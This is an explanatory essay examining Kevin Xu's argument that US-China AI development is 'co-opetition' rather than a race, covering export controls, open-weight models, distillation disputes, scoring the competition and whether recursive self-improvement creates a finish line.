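# Kevin Xu on whether the US and China are in an AI race

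## Who is Kevin Xu, and how did he describe US-China AI before DeepSeek?

Kevin Xu is an American investor who writes *Interconnected*, a newsletter about technology, business and relations between the United States and China. He thinks "race" is the wrong word for how the two countries develop artificial intelligence, because it implies an end point that does not exist and a zero-sum contest that does more harm than good. He made this argument in November 2025 in Interconnected's *From Race to Co-opetition*, where he wrote that he had repeatedly used the word himself out of laziness and would say "co-opetition" from then on.

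Xu moved from China to Canada as a child, went to high school in California and studied international relations at Brown University, hoping to become a diplomat. Instead, according to Interconnected's *Re-Introduction*, he joined Barack Obama's first presidential campaign and then spent a few years in Washington, at the White House and the Commerce Department. The Commerce Department administers American controls on chip exports, but Xu's work in government was mostly press and communications.

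He then studied law at Stanford, where he also took graduate computer science courses, and went to work for PingCAP, a database company built on open-source software, which anyone may read, reuse and change. Later he led international expansion at GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site that hosts much of the world's open-source code. These jobs explain more of his thinking about China than his time at the White House does. He regards building on other people's published work as normal, and he has little patience with commentators who have never built or run anything. He started the newsletter in February 2020 and writes most of it in both English and Chinese, because he thinks speakers of the two languages know less and less about each other.

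Xu also has a financial interest in the subject. He runs Interconnected Capital, which he calls a "long-only global technology hedge fund", meaning that it buys shares and does not bet on prices falling. It invests in what he calls the picks and shovels of AI, the businesses that supply others working on AI. His *2024 Annual Letter* (2025) lists the fund's positions on 1 January 2025, including the AI computing provider Nebius, the Chinese cloud company Kingsoft Cloud, the software firms Elastic, GitLab and Twilio, and the electricity utility Entergy. In the same letter, he put the chance of a US-China "grand bargain" at a high single-digit percentage and said the upside would be asymmetrically large.

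Xu also claims to be independent. In the co-opetition essay he wrote that warlike metaphors attract readers, that newsletter writers who live on open rates and paid subscriptions have a reason to use them, and that he is lucky not to be one of those writers. He does sell a premium edition, which he says includes portfolio deep dives and early access to investment deals. His letters invite wealthy readers to ask about investing with him, and in *Q3 2024 Clock Starts Anew* (2024) he reported raising a small round from "friends and family of Interconnected". So he may not need the subscriptions, but his income does depend on AI and, to some extent, on how Washington and Beijing get along.

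It is harder to say which way that interest biases him. Better relations would probably help a fund that owns a Chinese cloud company. But politicians often cite the race to justify spending on data centres and power, and that spending benefits anyone who owns the companies supplying them. Xu could therefore have kept calling it a race and still promoted his own portfolio.

### What Washington meant by a race

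Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American worry about losing an AI race with China to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American executives soon began using the threat in their own arguments to Washington. Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep pace; one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, after a scandal over Facebook's handling of personal data, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese ones. The same year Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who had worked for Google and Microsoft in China, described AI as a two-player game, with every other country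 lining up behind one of the players. Pablo Chavez, a former Google Cloud executive, recalled the remark in ChinaTalk's *Sovereign AI*, a 2024 interview with him and Xu.

AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* says a sporadic talking point then became an institutional position. This happened mainly through the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up and former Google head Eric Schmidt chaired. In 2021 the commission called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment.

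The finish line officials had in mind for the race was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Transformer describes three beliefs that spread through the Biden administration after ChatGPT appeared: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever got there first would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead that nobody could later reverse. The argument depends on all three. If AGI is decades away, a rival has time to get around any barrier. If it arrives gradually, the country in second place can copy and catch up. If the lead doesn't last, arriving first is useful but doesn't settle the race. But if all three beliefs are true, slowing the other side down becomes as useful as speeding up.

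The obvious way to slow China down was to restrict its access to compute, the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that companies use to train and run AI models. In October 2022 the United States imposed sweeping export controls on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Officials called their approach "small yard, high fence", meaning that they would guard a few sensitive technologies tightly and leave other trade open. By August 2024 the podcaster Kaiser Kuo thought the controls were becoming both broader and stricter. Introducing Xu as a guest in Kuo (2024), *China's Response to U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls*, he quoted with approval the historian Niall Ferguson's description of the policy as technological containment, an attempt to hold back China's progress itself.

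But the controls came a month before ChatGPT, and fear of AGI was only part of the reason for them. When Jordan Schneider, who runs the newsletter ChinaTalk, appeared with Xu on Bloomberg's *Odd Lots* podcast in July 2024, he gave a plainer reason, which doesn't depend on AI competition having a finish line. He said that competing nations try to maximise their economic and military power, and that AI is the technology with the most potential to change both. He pointed to a September 2022 speech in which Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that being ahead was no longer enough and that America needed as large a lead as possible.

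The definition of winning has also changed. David Sacks, as AI adviser in Donald Trump's White House, said that winning means the world runs on American technology, which is an argument for selling chips abroad rather than withholding them. Transformer presents the race as a story that industry persuaded government to accept, though it allows that some of the people promoting it believed it. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded think tanks that the article credits with shaping Biden's policy. Industry's promotion of the race framing is good evidence of why it spread, but doesn't show whether it is wrong.

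### What Xu said in 2023 and 2024

In June 2023 Xu was writing about cooperation. In Interconnected's *China's Underestimated AI Convening Power*, he accepted that Chinese language models trailed American ones and would continue to do so, because of tighter regulation, poorer training data and trouble getting the best Nvidia chips. But he thought observers overlooked China's ability to bring all the important people together. He had seen that power at work in the White House, and he now saw it at a conference in Beijing hosted by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research lab backed by the science ministry and the city government. Four winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, took part. Altman spoke by live link although OpenAI did not offer its products in China, and Yann LeCun of Meta joined live from France at four in the morning, though he could have sent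 a recording.

Xu concluded from this that no serious person who wants a global framework for regulating AI should think it could work without China. He added that the prospect of robots killing everyone might be the best chance of getting Biden and Xi Jinping into the same room.

The conference is weak evidence for that. A government that signs a treaty gives up some of its freedom, which is a much bigger commitment than a scientist losing an hour of sleep to give a talk, and Xu himself conceded that the academy had far less influence than the White House. But the conclusion barely depends on the conference, because rules that leave out one of the two main countries building advanced models do not cover the problem.

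Eighteen months later, Xu gave a less encouraging account to Kevin Frazier of the legal publication *Lawfare*, in the episode *Kevin Xu on the State of the AI Arms Race* (Frazier, Xu and Patja, 2024). He said that, as far as he knew, China had no AI safety institute and had not attended a recent meeting of such institutes in San Francisco, and that several Chinese agencies were fighting over who should be responsible for the work. He took this as a sign that Beijing gave AI safety a lower priority than Washington did. China could still convene the world's scientists, but it was less clear that it would soon lead the writing of global rules.

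In 2024, Xu usually called the contest between the US and China a "competition". The word appears in the titles of two posts from that year in Interconnected's *Archive*, and "race" appears in none. In July 2024, in Interconnected's *Swing Vote of Global AI Competition*, he noted that people often framed AI as a one-on-one battle with a "Cold War II" undertone, and wondered in a parenthesis whether there was "any winning at all". That doubt fits awkwardly with the rest of his argument, which implied that someone would win by casting Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar as swing voters who could tip the result.

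His interest in these other countries gave him a better reason for doubt than his parenthetical remark did. He told ChinaTalk that he once thought "sovereign AI", the idea that each state should control its own models and data, was an Nvidia sales campaign. He changed his mind when he considered that a language model reflects the attitudes in its training text, much of which is American, and that India or Japan might reasonably want something different. He made the same point on *Odd Lots*, where he said that a model codifies a people's culture and its version of the truth. A government that wants AI for this reason loses nothing when another country releases a model first.

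He also noticed that the Chinese leadership's plans bore little resemblance to a rush to build AGI. In July 2024 the Communist Party issued a long statement of economic policy after a meeting called the Third Plenum. The statement mentioned artificial intelligence throughout, but Xu told Kuo he had found only one mention of generative AI, the kind behind ChatGPT, in a passage on governing cyberspace and managing online opinion. Party documents are an imperfect guide to what companies do, though. On *Odd Lots* a few weeks earlier, Xu had described a leading Chinese start-up as committed to building AGI.

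By November 2024 he sounded more like the people he would later criticise. In Interconnected's *What Does Hitting Scaling Law Limit Mean for US-China AI Competition*, he called the competition "zero-sum" and said the United States was winning it in both advanced chips and models, with export controls keeping China reliably behind. He traced the zero-sum thinking to the "scaling law", the observation that models improve in proportion to the compute and data that go into them. On this view, if that continues, enough chips and electricity will produce AGI, and AGI in the hands of the wrong country could end in catastrophe. Xu said this reasoning had contributed to the export controls, investment in nuclear power and looser rules for building it. He thought that if scaling stalled, AGI would seem further off and the competition would cool, at least for a while.

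In 2024, Xu treated the US-China AI contest as zero-sum for a reason that might go away, but a year later he treated that zero-sum quality as a false impression created by the word "race". This was more than a change of wording, since he had mostly been writing "competition" already.

Xu's clearest uses of the word "race" come from his *Lawfare* interview, recorded on 2 December 2024, the day Washington announced a new round of export controls. The "arms race" in the title was not his phrase, and Frazier opened by calling it "purported". But Xu spoke of watching "this competition or race or however you want to frame it", and later of America having enough of a lead to "keep going with this AI race". In the first remark, he doesn't seem to care much which word he uses, which fits his later charge of laziness well enough.

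Another of Xu's 2024 answers seems to conflict with his 2025 view that the race framing does more harm than good. Frazier asked whether talk of a contest between superpowers might delay the more useful applications of AI. Xu replied that he saw the effects as "mostly positive", because the competition had revived American interest in nuclear power and might lead to a better electricity grid. But he thought Washington was a little obsessed with keeping chips from China and paid too little attention to making things at home, where Intel was floundering and had just lost its chief executive. The two views can be reconciled, because in 2024 he was counting benefits to American industry and in 2025 he was thinking about both countries, but Frazier had asked him almost directly whether the framing did harm, and he had answered that it mostly did good.

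Xu was firmer about open models. In July 2024 he had written a post for paying subscribers, *Llama 3.1 and Its Geopolitical Implications* (2024), about Meta's free family of models; its public subtitle includes the phrase "allowing output for training". In the interview Frazier asked about the common belief that Chinese AI simply depended on Llama. Xu called it a half myth. He said that Chinese companies did take each new version apart as soon as it appeared, but that nobody can steal what the owner has published for others to use. He called Llama an open-weight model, not an open-source one, because anyone can download and run its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, but Meta had not opened the data and code that he considered more important.

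The week before, two Chinese companies, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had disproved the other half of the myth by coming close to matching o1, an OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering. OpenAI had not released o1's weights, so the two companies could not have copied them. Both planned to release their versions openly. Xu estimated that China was a year to a year and a half behind the best American models, but added that the gap depended on the day you asked. Seven weeks later, on the day of Trump's inauguration, DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and capable reasoning model that anyone could download. The alarm that followed in America became known as the DeepSeek moment.

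## Why did he stop calling it a race?

Xu gave up the word "race" on 25 November 2025, ten months after the DeepSeek moment. He wrote that long flights and then an illness had kept him away from the news, and that he had used the time to think about more than five years of his own writing. He didn't name DeepSeek as the reason, but he had published several posts about open models since January, and his picture of the competition changes from one to the next. It is therefore reasonable to infer that DeepSeek started the change.

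### From DeepSeek to gpt-oss

Xu wrote *DeepSeek Diffusion* (2025) for paying subscribers on 7 February, less than three weeks after R1 came out. Its public subtitle is "It's about open vs closed, not (just) about the US vs China". By including "(just)", Xu still allows for a contest between countries, but he adds a division that doesn't follow national borders. Meta and DeepSeek were giving their models away, while OpenAI and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, kept their best ones closed.

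Changing who is competing still leaves a race, though. An August 2026 Fortune article makes much the same point as Xu's subtitle and concludes that "the true race is really between open and closed".

Xu went further in *China's Structural Advantage in Open Source AI* (June 2025), where he said that Chinese labs competed "more fiercely with each other" than with American ones. If he was right, it is odd to treat China as a single competitor. His example was Alibaba's response to DeepSeek, which released R1 a week before Chinese New Year. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, later said that the company's AI team cancelled its holiday travel and slept at the office until it had a competing model, which it released on the eve of the holiday. Xu pointed out that people at Alibaba lost more sleep over DeepSeek than people at Meta or OpenAI did.

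In the same post, Xu explains why Chinese labs publish so much. They were behind when ChatGPT appeared, and giving a model away is an old tactic for catching up and weakening whoever is ahead. Meta had released Llama for the same reason. Xu thought the tactic, defensive at first, then brought Chinese labs academic recruits and outside contributors. According to the Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica, the leading American labs were all doing more or less the same work in secret. Xu suspected that much of the $365 billion six big companies would spend on AI data centres that year would go to this duplicated work.

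Xu also credited China with an advantage in data in the post, but a year later, in *Why Do (Some) Chinese AI Labs Distill?* (2026), he called that advantage a myth except in fields such as manufacturing.

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of reasoning models that anyone could download. In *From DeepSeek-R1 to gpt-oss* (2025), published the same day, Xu argued that DeepSeek had pushed OpenAI into releasing them. He noted that both companies used a licence with almost no restrictions, let users see the model's full reasoning before its answer, and published some of their tools. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) confirms the licence and the visible reasoning. These similarities are weaker evidence than Xu suggests. Alibaba used the same licence as OpenAI, and Xu himself gives another reason for showing the reasoning: people want to check each step when a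 model acts on their behalf. The timing is better evidence, because Sam Altman had said about six months earlier, soon after R1, that OpenAI was on "the wrong side of history" in keeping its models closed.

Xu called the release a rare example, perhaps the only one, of technology competition between the two countries that benefited both of them and everyone else. In most of the rest, he wrote, they took things away from each other, such as chips and rare earths. He accepted that some of this rested on valid security concerns, but thought this kind of competition let the most frightening story win instead of the best technology.

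A day later, the news site Axios ran *OpenAI's new models reshape the race with China* (2025). The headline and Xu's description can both be right. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked the larger gpt-oss model first among American open-weight models but behind DeepSeek's and Alibaba's, and people in both countries could still use all of them.

In his August post, Xu treated positive-sum competition as a rare exception, but by November he thought "zero-sum" was the wrong description of US-China AI as a whole. Some of the evidence he used in November, such as Chinese firms building on Llama, was already old in August, so he seems to have given known facts more weight. He may also have become more hopeful about the two governments. In his 2024 annual letter, he put the chance of a grand bargain in the high single digits, while a subscribers' post on Interconnected from 12 August is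 titled "P(Grand Bargain) = 55%".

### Three things at once

Xu chose "co-opetition", an established business term, partly because it sounds made up and so gets attention. In his November essay in Interconnected, he used it to describe three things he thinks are happening together.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI compete hard with one another, and Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot compete at least as hard. Since American and Chinese companies are largely shut out of each other's home markets, they compete for customers in places like the Middle East and Southeast Asia. Xu approves of this competition. He says that if AI is as transformative as people claim, it wouldn't be healthy for one winner to take everything. That gives a reason to hope nobody wins outright, but it doesn't show that an outright win is impossible.

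His main evidence for cooperation is a figure from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. As Xu reports it, researchers from the two countries co-wrote 12% of the AI papers the center examined for 2022–2024. Xu claims only that this is "quantifiably not 0", which is enough to answer anyone who thinks cooperation has ended. The figure doesn't show whether cooperation is growing or shrinking, and as Xu says, the period ends before R1. The important work also may not appear in academic papers. After visiting Chinese labs in spring 2026, Xu reported in *ChinAI Mood* (2026) that more than one had told him academic conferences were too slow to reflect the latest research.

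The third element is co-opting, Xu's word for building on each other's work, often without credit. In the first two years after ChatGPT, Chinese start-ups such as 01.ai trained models from Llama, and China's big cloud companies rushed to offer it to customers. By 2025 American companies were also using Chinese models. Xu names Airbnb, the coding company Cursor and the automation company UiPath, and says that others prefer not to admit it. His favourite case is Deep Cogito, an American start-up that announced "the best open-weight LLM by a US company", which turned out to be an adapted version of DeepSeek's V3.

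Later figures support him on the scale of this. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 69% of new adaptations of open models by February 2026, up from 1% in January 2024. Sequoia invests in start-ups that benefit from free models, but it took the figure from a separate report. Xu is less careful about the Chinese side. He said on AI Proem's podcast *Sovereign AI, Open Source, and the Gulf's Big Bet*, recorded on 30 December 2025, that more or less every Chinese lab had used Llama as its basic building block. But a year earlier he had told *Lawfare* that Chinese dependence on Llama was half a myth.

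It's hard to see why all this borrowing would make the two sides less than rivals, since competitors borrow because they want to win. Elon Musk's xAI competes with OpenAI, and Musk has taken OpenAI to court. When asked at the trial whether xAI had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, he answered "Partly" and said that AI companies generally do this to one another. *The distillation panic* includes the exchange. It comes from Interconnects, a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that has no connection with Xu's despite the similar name.

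Borrowing does count against two other parts of the race story. It makes a lead harder to keep, and it lets one side gain without the other losing what it had. Alibaba still has Qwen when Airbnb uses it, and may even benefit if developers get used to its models. But AI companies can still lose customers. An American company that runs a free Chinese model isn't paying OpenAI for that work, and Xu himself says labs use open models to erode a leader's position.

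Xu also double counts open source, mentioning it in the essay under both cooperation and co-opting. On AI Proem he called it the best example of cooperation and perhaps its "last bastion", then gave Airbnb's use of Qwen as an example of co-opting. But Airbnb can download a model without agreeing on anything with Alibaba, or even speaking to it. If that is co-opting, the remaining evidence for cooperation is mostly the 12% of papers and whatever joint work goes on quietly in start-ups.

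Chinese labs may not keep sharing their models. Xu found them dividing over whether to publish models with a trillion parameters or more. Some saw publishing them as a waste and preferred to sell access, since hardly anyone can run a model that size on their own machines.

### Why the word survives

Xu expects everyone else to keep saying "race". He had seen how conflict attracts readers. On AI Proem, he recalled that he wrote about plenty of other subjects but only the US-China posts got picked up. He thinks governments use the word because a race motivates people to do big things, even when the description is wrong.

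He says in the essay that the zero-sum view does more harm than good, but doesn't list the harms. He gives the clearest example in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (June 2026), an op-ed he wrote with Lambert. They called China "a fierce competitor", and argued that if Washington restricted open models for that reason, American start-ups would suffer and other countries would adopt Chinese models anyway. So Xu accepts that China is a rival, but objects when people use the rivalry to justify policies that would hurt America.

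Other critics of the word object to different things. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) says that it obscures differences between two countries with different goals. In its account, private investment drives American AI and state planning drives Chinese AI, with America ahead in software and China in robots and other physical uses. This is hard to reconcile with Xu's description of labs in both countries competing for the same customers with similar products. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* keeps the word but redefines the contest as a "platform race" in which several winners can coexist. That deals with the zero-sum problem just as well as "co-opetition" does, using a word that people already use.

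### Keeping score

About a month after the essay, the Wall Street Journal published a feature in which Xu and five others scored the US-China AI competition as an American football game at half-time. All six had the United States ahead. Xu's score was 29 to 25. In *The AI Competition as a Football Game* (2026), he explained that he had scored five layers of the industry separately (energy, infrastructure capacity, chips, underlying models, and applications) and added up the results. He had China ahead 7 to 3 on energy and the United States ahead 26 to 18 on the other four layers combined. Only subscribers can see his separate scores for those four layers and his reasons for them.

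The comparison depends heavily on the decision to add the layers' scores. Adding implies that an extra point of electricity makes up for a missing point of chips, but a data centre needs both. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* makes the broader point that nobody is sure which factors matter most or how they interact. Suppose instead that a country can go only as fast as its weakest layer allows. America's weakest layer scores 3 at most. China scored 18 points across four layers, so at least one of them scored below 5, and that score could be above or below America's lowest. On that reading, we can't tell from the public numbers who is ahead.

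Someone who rejects the idea of a race can still keep score like this, up to a point. People compare two supermarkets' sales every year without expecting one to win and the other to close. Competition is one of the three parts of co-opetition, and a score can describe that part. But "half-time" implies a fixed end, which Xu says AI doesn't have. A football score also can't account for co-opting. If Airbnb builds a good service on Qwen, an American company has a better application because a Chinese company made a better model, and it isn't obvious which country should get the points.

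Xu was aware of some of this. He called the headline result "overly simplistic", and after using the word "competition" in his opening sentence, he added that "co-opetition" was more accurate. The analogy came from the newspaper, but he chose to go along with it and then put it in his own title.

### Whether there is a finish line

The most important part of Xu's case is his claim that AI has no end point, because two countries can be in a race however much they cooperate and borrow from each other, if there is a finish line. On AI Proem, he defended the claim by saying that even the most fervent believer in AGI doesn't think of it as "a static endpoint" where the work is finished.

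That is probably true, but the people he disagrees with could be right even if the work is never finished. There only has to be a point after which the country behind can't catch up. Recursive self-improvement could create one. AI would become good enough at AI research to build better AI, which would in turn be better at research, and the cycle would continue with less and less human help. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes this as the leading American labs' dominant theory of how AGI will come about.

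A lab that is six months behind has only a minor problem if research moves at a steady pace. But if the leader's AI speeds up research until a month of work achieves what used to take a year, a six-month gap equals six years of work at the old pace. The leader might use that lead to build weapons or defences that its rival can't match.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made a similar argument in a January 2025 essay about DeepSeek and export controls. He wrote that because AI can eventually help make smarter AI, a country might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that AI was producing much of Anthropic's code and already speeding up work on its next models. He added that one generation of AI might be building the next by itself within a year or two. Anthropic gains if Washington believes him, but he is also describing work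 inside the company that outsiders can't see.

Xu could reply that the gap would close before it became decisive. Research needs chips and experiments as well as ideas, so even very fast AI researchers might spend much of their time waiting for hardware. The country behind can also borrow from open models, which Fortune reports may be only a few months behind the best closed ones. Co-opting would help Xu most here, because it gives a reason to doubt that any lead can last. But open models stay open only while their makers want them to, and a lab that thought it was about to gain a permanent lead would have good reason to stop publishing and restrict access to its best model.

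The change is also hard to reconcile with Xu's earlier reasoning. In November 2024 he expected the zero-sum competition to ease if scaling stalled. But in *ChinAI Mood* he wrote that compute scaling was "nowhere near hitting a wall". By his 2024 argument, the pressure towards a zero-sum contest should still be there, and the co-opetition essay doesn't explain why it would have gone.

Xu found better material on the same trip, when he and a group of other writers and researchers spent nine days in four cities asking people at Chinese labs what they meant by AGI. Several people at different labs said that "AGI is when the AI can replace me!" A researcher at Moonshot joked that AGI was the friends you make along the way. A screen in the showroom of another lab, Z.ai, displayed a message that the company's journey to AGI was, and always would be, 42% complete, a reference to *The Hitchhiker's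 Guide to the Galaxy*. These don't sound like the answers of people in a national race. ChinaTalk adds that Chinese scientists tend to think human-level intelligence will require experience of the physical world, so they may not even be working toward the same goal as the US.

Afra Wang, who was on the trip, was less sure how to take the modest answers. In *Mandate of AI* (2026), she points out that the heads of DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax have all said publicly that they are building towards AGI. She thought wanting to be replaced was a safe thing for researchers to tell Westerners who might write it down. The answer is also less modest than it sounds, because an AI that could replace these researchers could do AI research, which Amodei expects to speed up AI development. It could matter who builds such an AI first, even if the researchers don't care.

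In June 2026, Xu wrote that labs that train on a rival's outputs could still overtake the rival because "humans are still the ones building AI (recursive self-improvement be damned)". The aside about recursive self-improvement is a joke, but his argument depends on it. Three days later, in the op-ed with Lambert, Xu complained that Anthropic had reduced its most advanced model's abilities when people used it to improve other models. That restriction would make little sense, and would hardly be worth complaining about, unless AI had already become useful for building AI, though it doesn't show that AI can build its successor alone.

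## What does he think export controls and other limits on China can achieve?

Xu objects to the word "race", but he thinks American restrictions on chips have slowed Chinese AI. He thinks stopping Chinese labs from training on the outputs of American models would achieve much less, and that restricting open-source AI would hurt America and help China.

### Chips

Xu gave his fullest assessment of the chip controls in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek*, an early 2025 interview, when some people were treating R1 as proof that the controls had failed. He said they had worked "reasonably well", and that without them Chinese labs would have got much further than DeepSeek or Alibaba had. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, seems to have agreed. According to the leak Xu considered most reliable, Liang had just said in a meeting with China's premier, Li Qiang, that export controls really hurt and that he needed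 more chips.

Xu had criticized the controls much more harshly in October 2023. In Interconnected's *Washington is using China to destroy open source*, he cited the Mate 60 Pro, a Huawei phone with a surprisingly advanced Chinese-made chip, as an example of what "poorly-conceived and poorly-executed" policy leads to. By December 2024 such chips worried him less. He told Frazier and colleagues that Chinese factories could still make advanced chips by using older equipment creatively, but that many came out faulty, so what mattered was how many working ones they could make in time.

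But he approved on two conditions. Building bigger versions of today's models had to be the way to AGI, and America's allies had to go along, because Japan and the Netherlands make much of the equipment that chip factories need. He said "it really doesn't matter" if the United States acted alone, and neither the Japanese nor the Dutch government seemed ready to match the latest American rules.

Xu told ChinaTalk that people who said export controls had failed were confusing tactics with strategy. In his account, "small yard, high fence" is the strategy, or why America restricts China, and the controls are a tactic, or how it does so. If the new Trump administration changed the strategy, the controls would change too, however well they were working.

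The distinction is useful, but Xu draws it in an odd place. "Small yard, high fence" describes how much to restrict and how tightly. The reason for the restrictions, as Jake Sullivan gave it in 2022, was that America needed as large a lead as possible. Xu didn't say whether he agreed, so "reasonably well" means that the controls did what Washington wanted, whether or not that was the right goal.

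Schneider asked whether there was a path between restricting China as much as possible and welcoming its progress as good for everyone. Xu suggested treating different uses of AI differently. He said military use is a conflict by nature, but business use is mostly about efficiency, and nobody would care whether a cure for cancer came from a democracy. He worried more about terrorists and other rogue actors than about governments. He also found AI-assisted cyberattacks a more plausible danger than deadlier physical weapons, though he said he didn't know military matters in depth.

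Chip controls would be hard to base on this idea, because the same chips can train a model for a hospital or an army. Xu himself counted the Pentagon's use of AI to manage its supplies as a business application. The idea works better as a guide to what the two governments could agree on. He had told Frazier about one such agreement, in which Biden and Xi committed to keeping a human in the loop when launching nuclear weapons.

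The controls also give China a reason to build its own chip industry, as Brookings points out, and Xu thought DeepSeek might help. Developers prefer Nvidia's chips partly because of CUDA, the software they use to program them, and Huawei has struggled to promote an alternative. DeepSeek's engineers had learned to program at a lower level than CUDA to get more out of their Nvidia chips. Xu thought the same skills could improve Huawei's software.

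### What he learned about compute in China

Xu's best evidence on chips comes from his tour of Chinese labs between 26 April and 4 May 2026. In Interconnected he names eleven labs he visited, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and ByteDance's Seed, and estimates that his group met researchers from about 85% of the leading ones. Because much of the talk was informal, he reports composite observations without attributing them to particular labs. These are hard to check because a reader can't tell whether a remark came from a giant like ByteDance or a small start-up.

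He found that the labs' most immediate obstacle to building bigger models was a shortage of compute, which American controls had made "irreparably worse". Most labs still ran on Nvidia chips they had bought before the rules tightened. Some legally rented capacity from cloud companies. Others may have used smuggled chips, but the visitors didn't ask because they had "no interest in being naughty guests". One set of hosts was astonished when the group told them roughly how many chips OpenAI has per researcher.

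Some labs put three of every five chips into research, one into pre-training, in which a model learns general patterns from a huge amount of data, and one into post-training, which teaches it particular skills such as coding. Others put about half into research. Xu thinks this makes sense when chips are scarce. A lab with only enough chips for a few big training runs can't risk wasting one, so it tests many small ideas first and keeps those that work.

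Chinese labs that want the controls lifted have a reason to tell American visitors that they are short of chips. But an outside analysis, Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, supports their claim. Nvidia supplied about 90% of China's AI compute before the controls. Huawei reportedly aimed to make 400,000 of its Ascend 910 chips in 2025, but Epoch AI judged this too few to train the largest models, because many of the chips were defective and several developers had to share them.

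Xu wrote that he had foreseen the shortage 18 months earlier, when it was "obvious then as it is now" that adding compute would keep improving models. But in his Interconnected post from that month, November 2024, he called the future of scaling "a toss up question", though he thought scaling was unlikely to stall soon.

In the same post, Xu argued that the most advanced chips matter most in pre-training, and that the controls kept Chinese AI "reliably 1-2 years behind" by denying China those chips. He expected the gap to widen by 2026, when Nvidia would be selling its new Blackwell chips in volume to most of the world but not to China. He had made the same forecast a month earlier in the title of a subscribers' post, *The US-China AI Gap Widens in 2026*.

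### How far behind China is

The gap has instead narrowed while Washington kept tightening the controls. Asia Society puts it at two to three months in 2026, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one, compared with 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. American private investment in AI was 23 times China's.

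Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026) reports that a Bloomberg analysis in August 2026 also found America's lead narrowing. The top American systems still score higher than the Chinese ones on benchmark tests.

These figures may understate how far behind China is. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, says that the way Chinese labs approach benchmarks makes them look a bit closer than they are, and that American labs keep some models for internal use. But even twice Asia Society's figure would be only four to six months, well short of Xu's one to two years.

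His forecast was wrong, but the controls may still have worked. Chinese labs could have caught up through better methods, but more slowly than they would have without the controls, because they were short of chips. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises Congress on China, takes roughly this view. It credits compute with helping to keep the top American models a step ahead, even though the gap "narrowed dramatically" in 2025.

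No gap, however small, could count against this defence, so Xu needs evidence that Chinese labs would have done something different with more chips. His tour provides some. If most labs can't do many large training runs, they would presumably do more with more hardware. It is unclear how much this would improve their models.

People who want tighter controls explain the narrowing differently. Gregory Allen, in testimony to the House science committee in 2025, blamed poor enforcement. He described smuggling deals worth more than $100 million, and smugglers who prepared for inspections by copying the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* points out that the need for compute keeps growing. Training GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips, and a leading model in 2030 could take millions. If that projection holds, China may find a future shortage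 harder to work around than this one.

In its 2025 policy recommendations, Anthropic also argued that the controls were urgent. It estimated that powerful AI might arrive by 2027 and wrote that the first country to build it would gain a decisive strategic advantage, so controls would do the most good immediately. Xu agrees with all of these people that chips hold China back, but he disagrees about how much a lead is worth because he doesn't believe AI development has a finish line.

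### Training on a rival's answers

A lab without enough chips can also distill someone else's model, which means training its own model on the outputs of that stronger one. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Xu calls it "adversarial distillation" when a lab distills a rival's model against the rival's terms of use.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models on an industrial scale, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In a passage Lambert quotes, Anthropic complained that distillation lets a competitor acquire powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them independently.

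Xu published his answer in Interconnected in June, after almost four months of thought. He began by noting that the three accused labs are all independent companies short of good training data. The labs inside ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi can use data from their parent companies' other businesses, just as Google can train its models on YouTube. Independent Chinese labs can't easily buy such data either. American labs pay millions of dollars to companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, which hire engineers and consultants to label and evaluate data, but China has no full-fledged industry like this. One Chinese team said it had tried local suppliers and found the quality too poor to be worth the time.

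Xu thinks China could fix this fairly easily, because labelling data is a low-margin business that almost anyone can enter. He expects companies to appear once labs are willing to pay. He says building the most advanced chipmaking machines is far harder. He therefore expects that if American companies blocked distillation completely, some independent labs would suffer "a temporary setback" and the big companies' labs would suffer less. He concedes that the big companies' labs may distil too, and that Anthropic may not have caught them.

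Lambert gives a different reason for distilling, which is that it is a shortcut to more compute. A lab with plenty of chips can run models itself to produce training data, while a lab that can't get the chips can pay for answers from a model running on somebody else's. A Chinese data-labelling industry would replace only part of what labs get from distillation. If Lambert is right, blocking distillation would make the chip controls hold Chinese labs back more, and the setback could last as long as the chip shortage.

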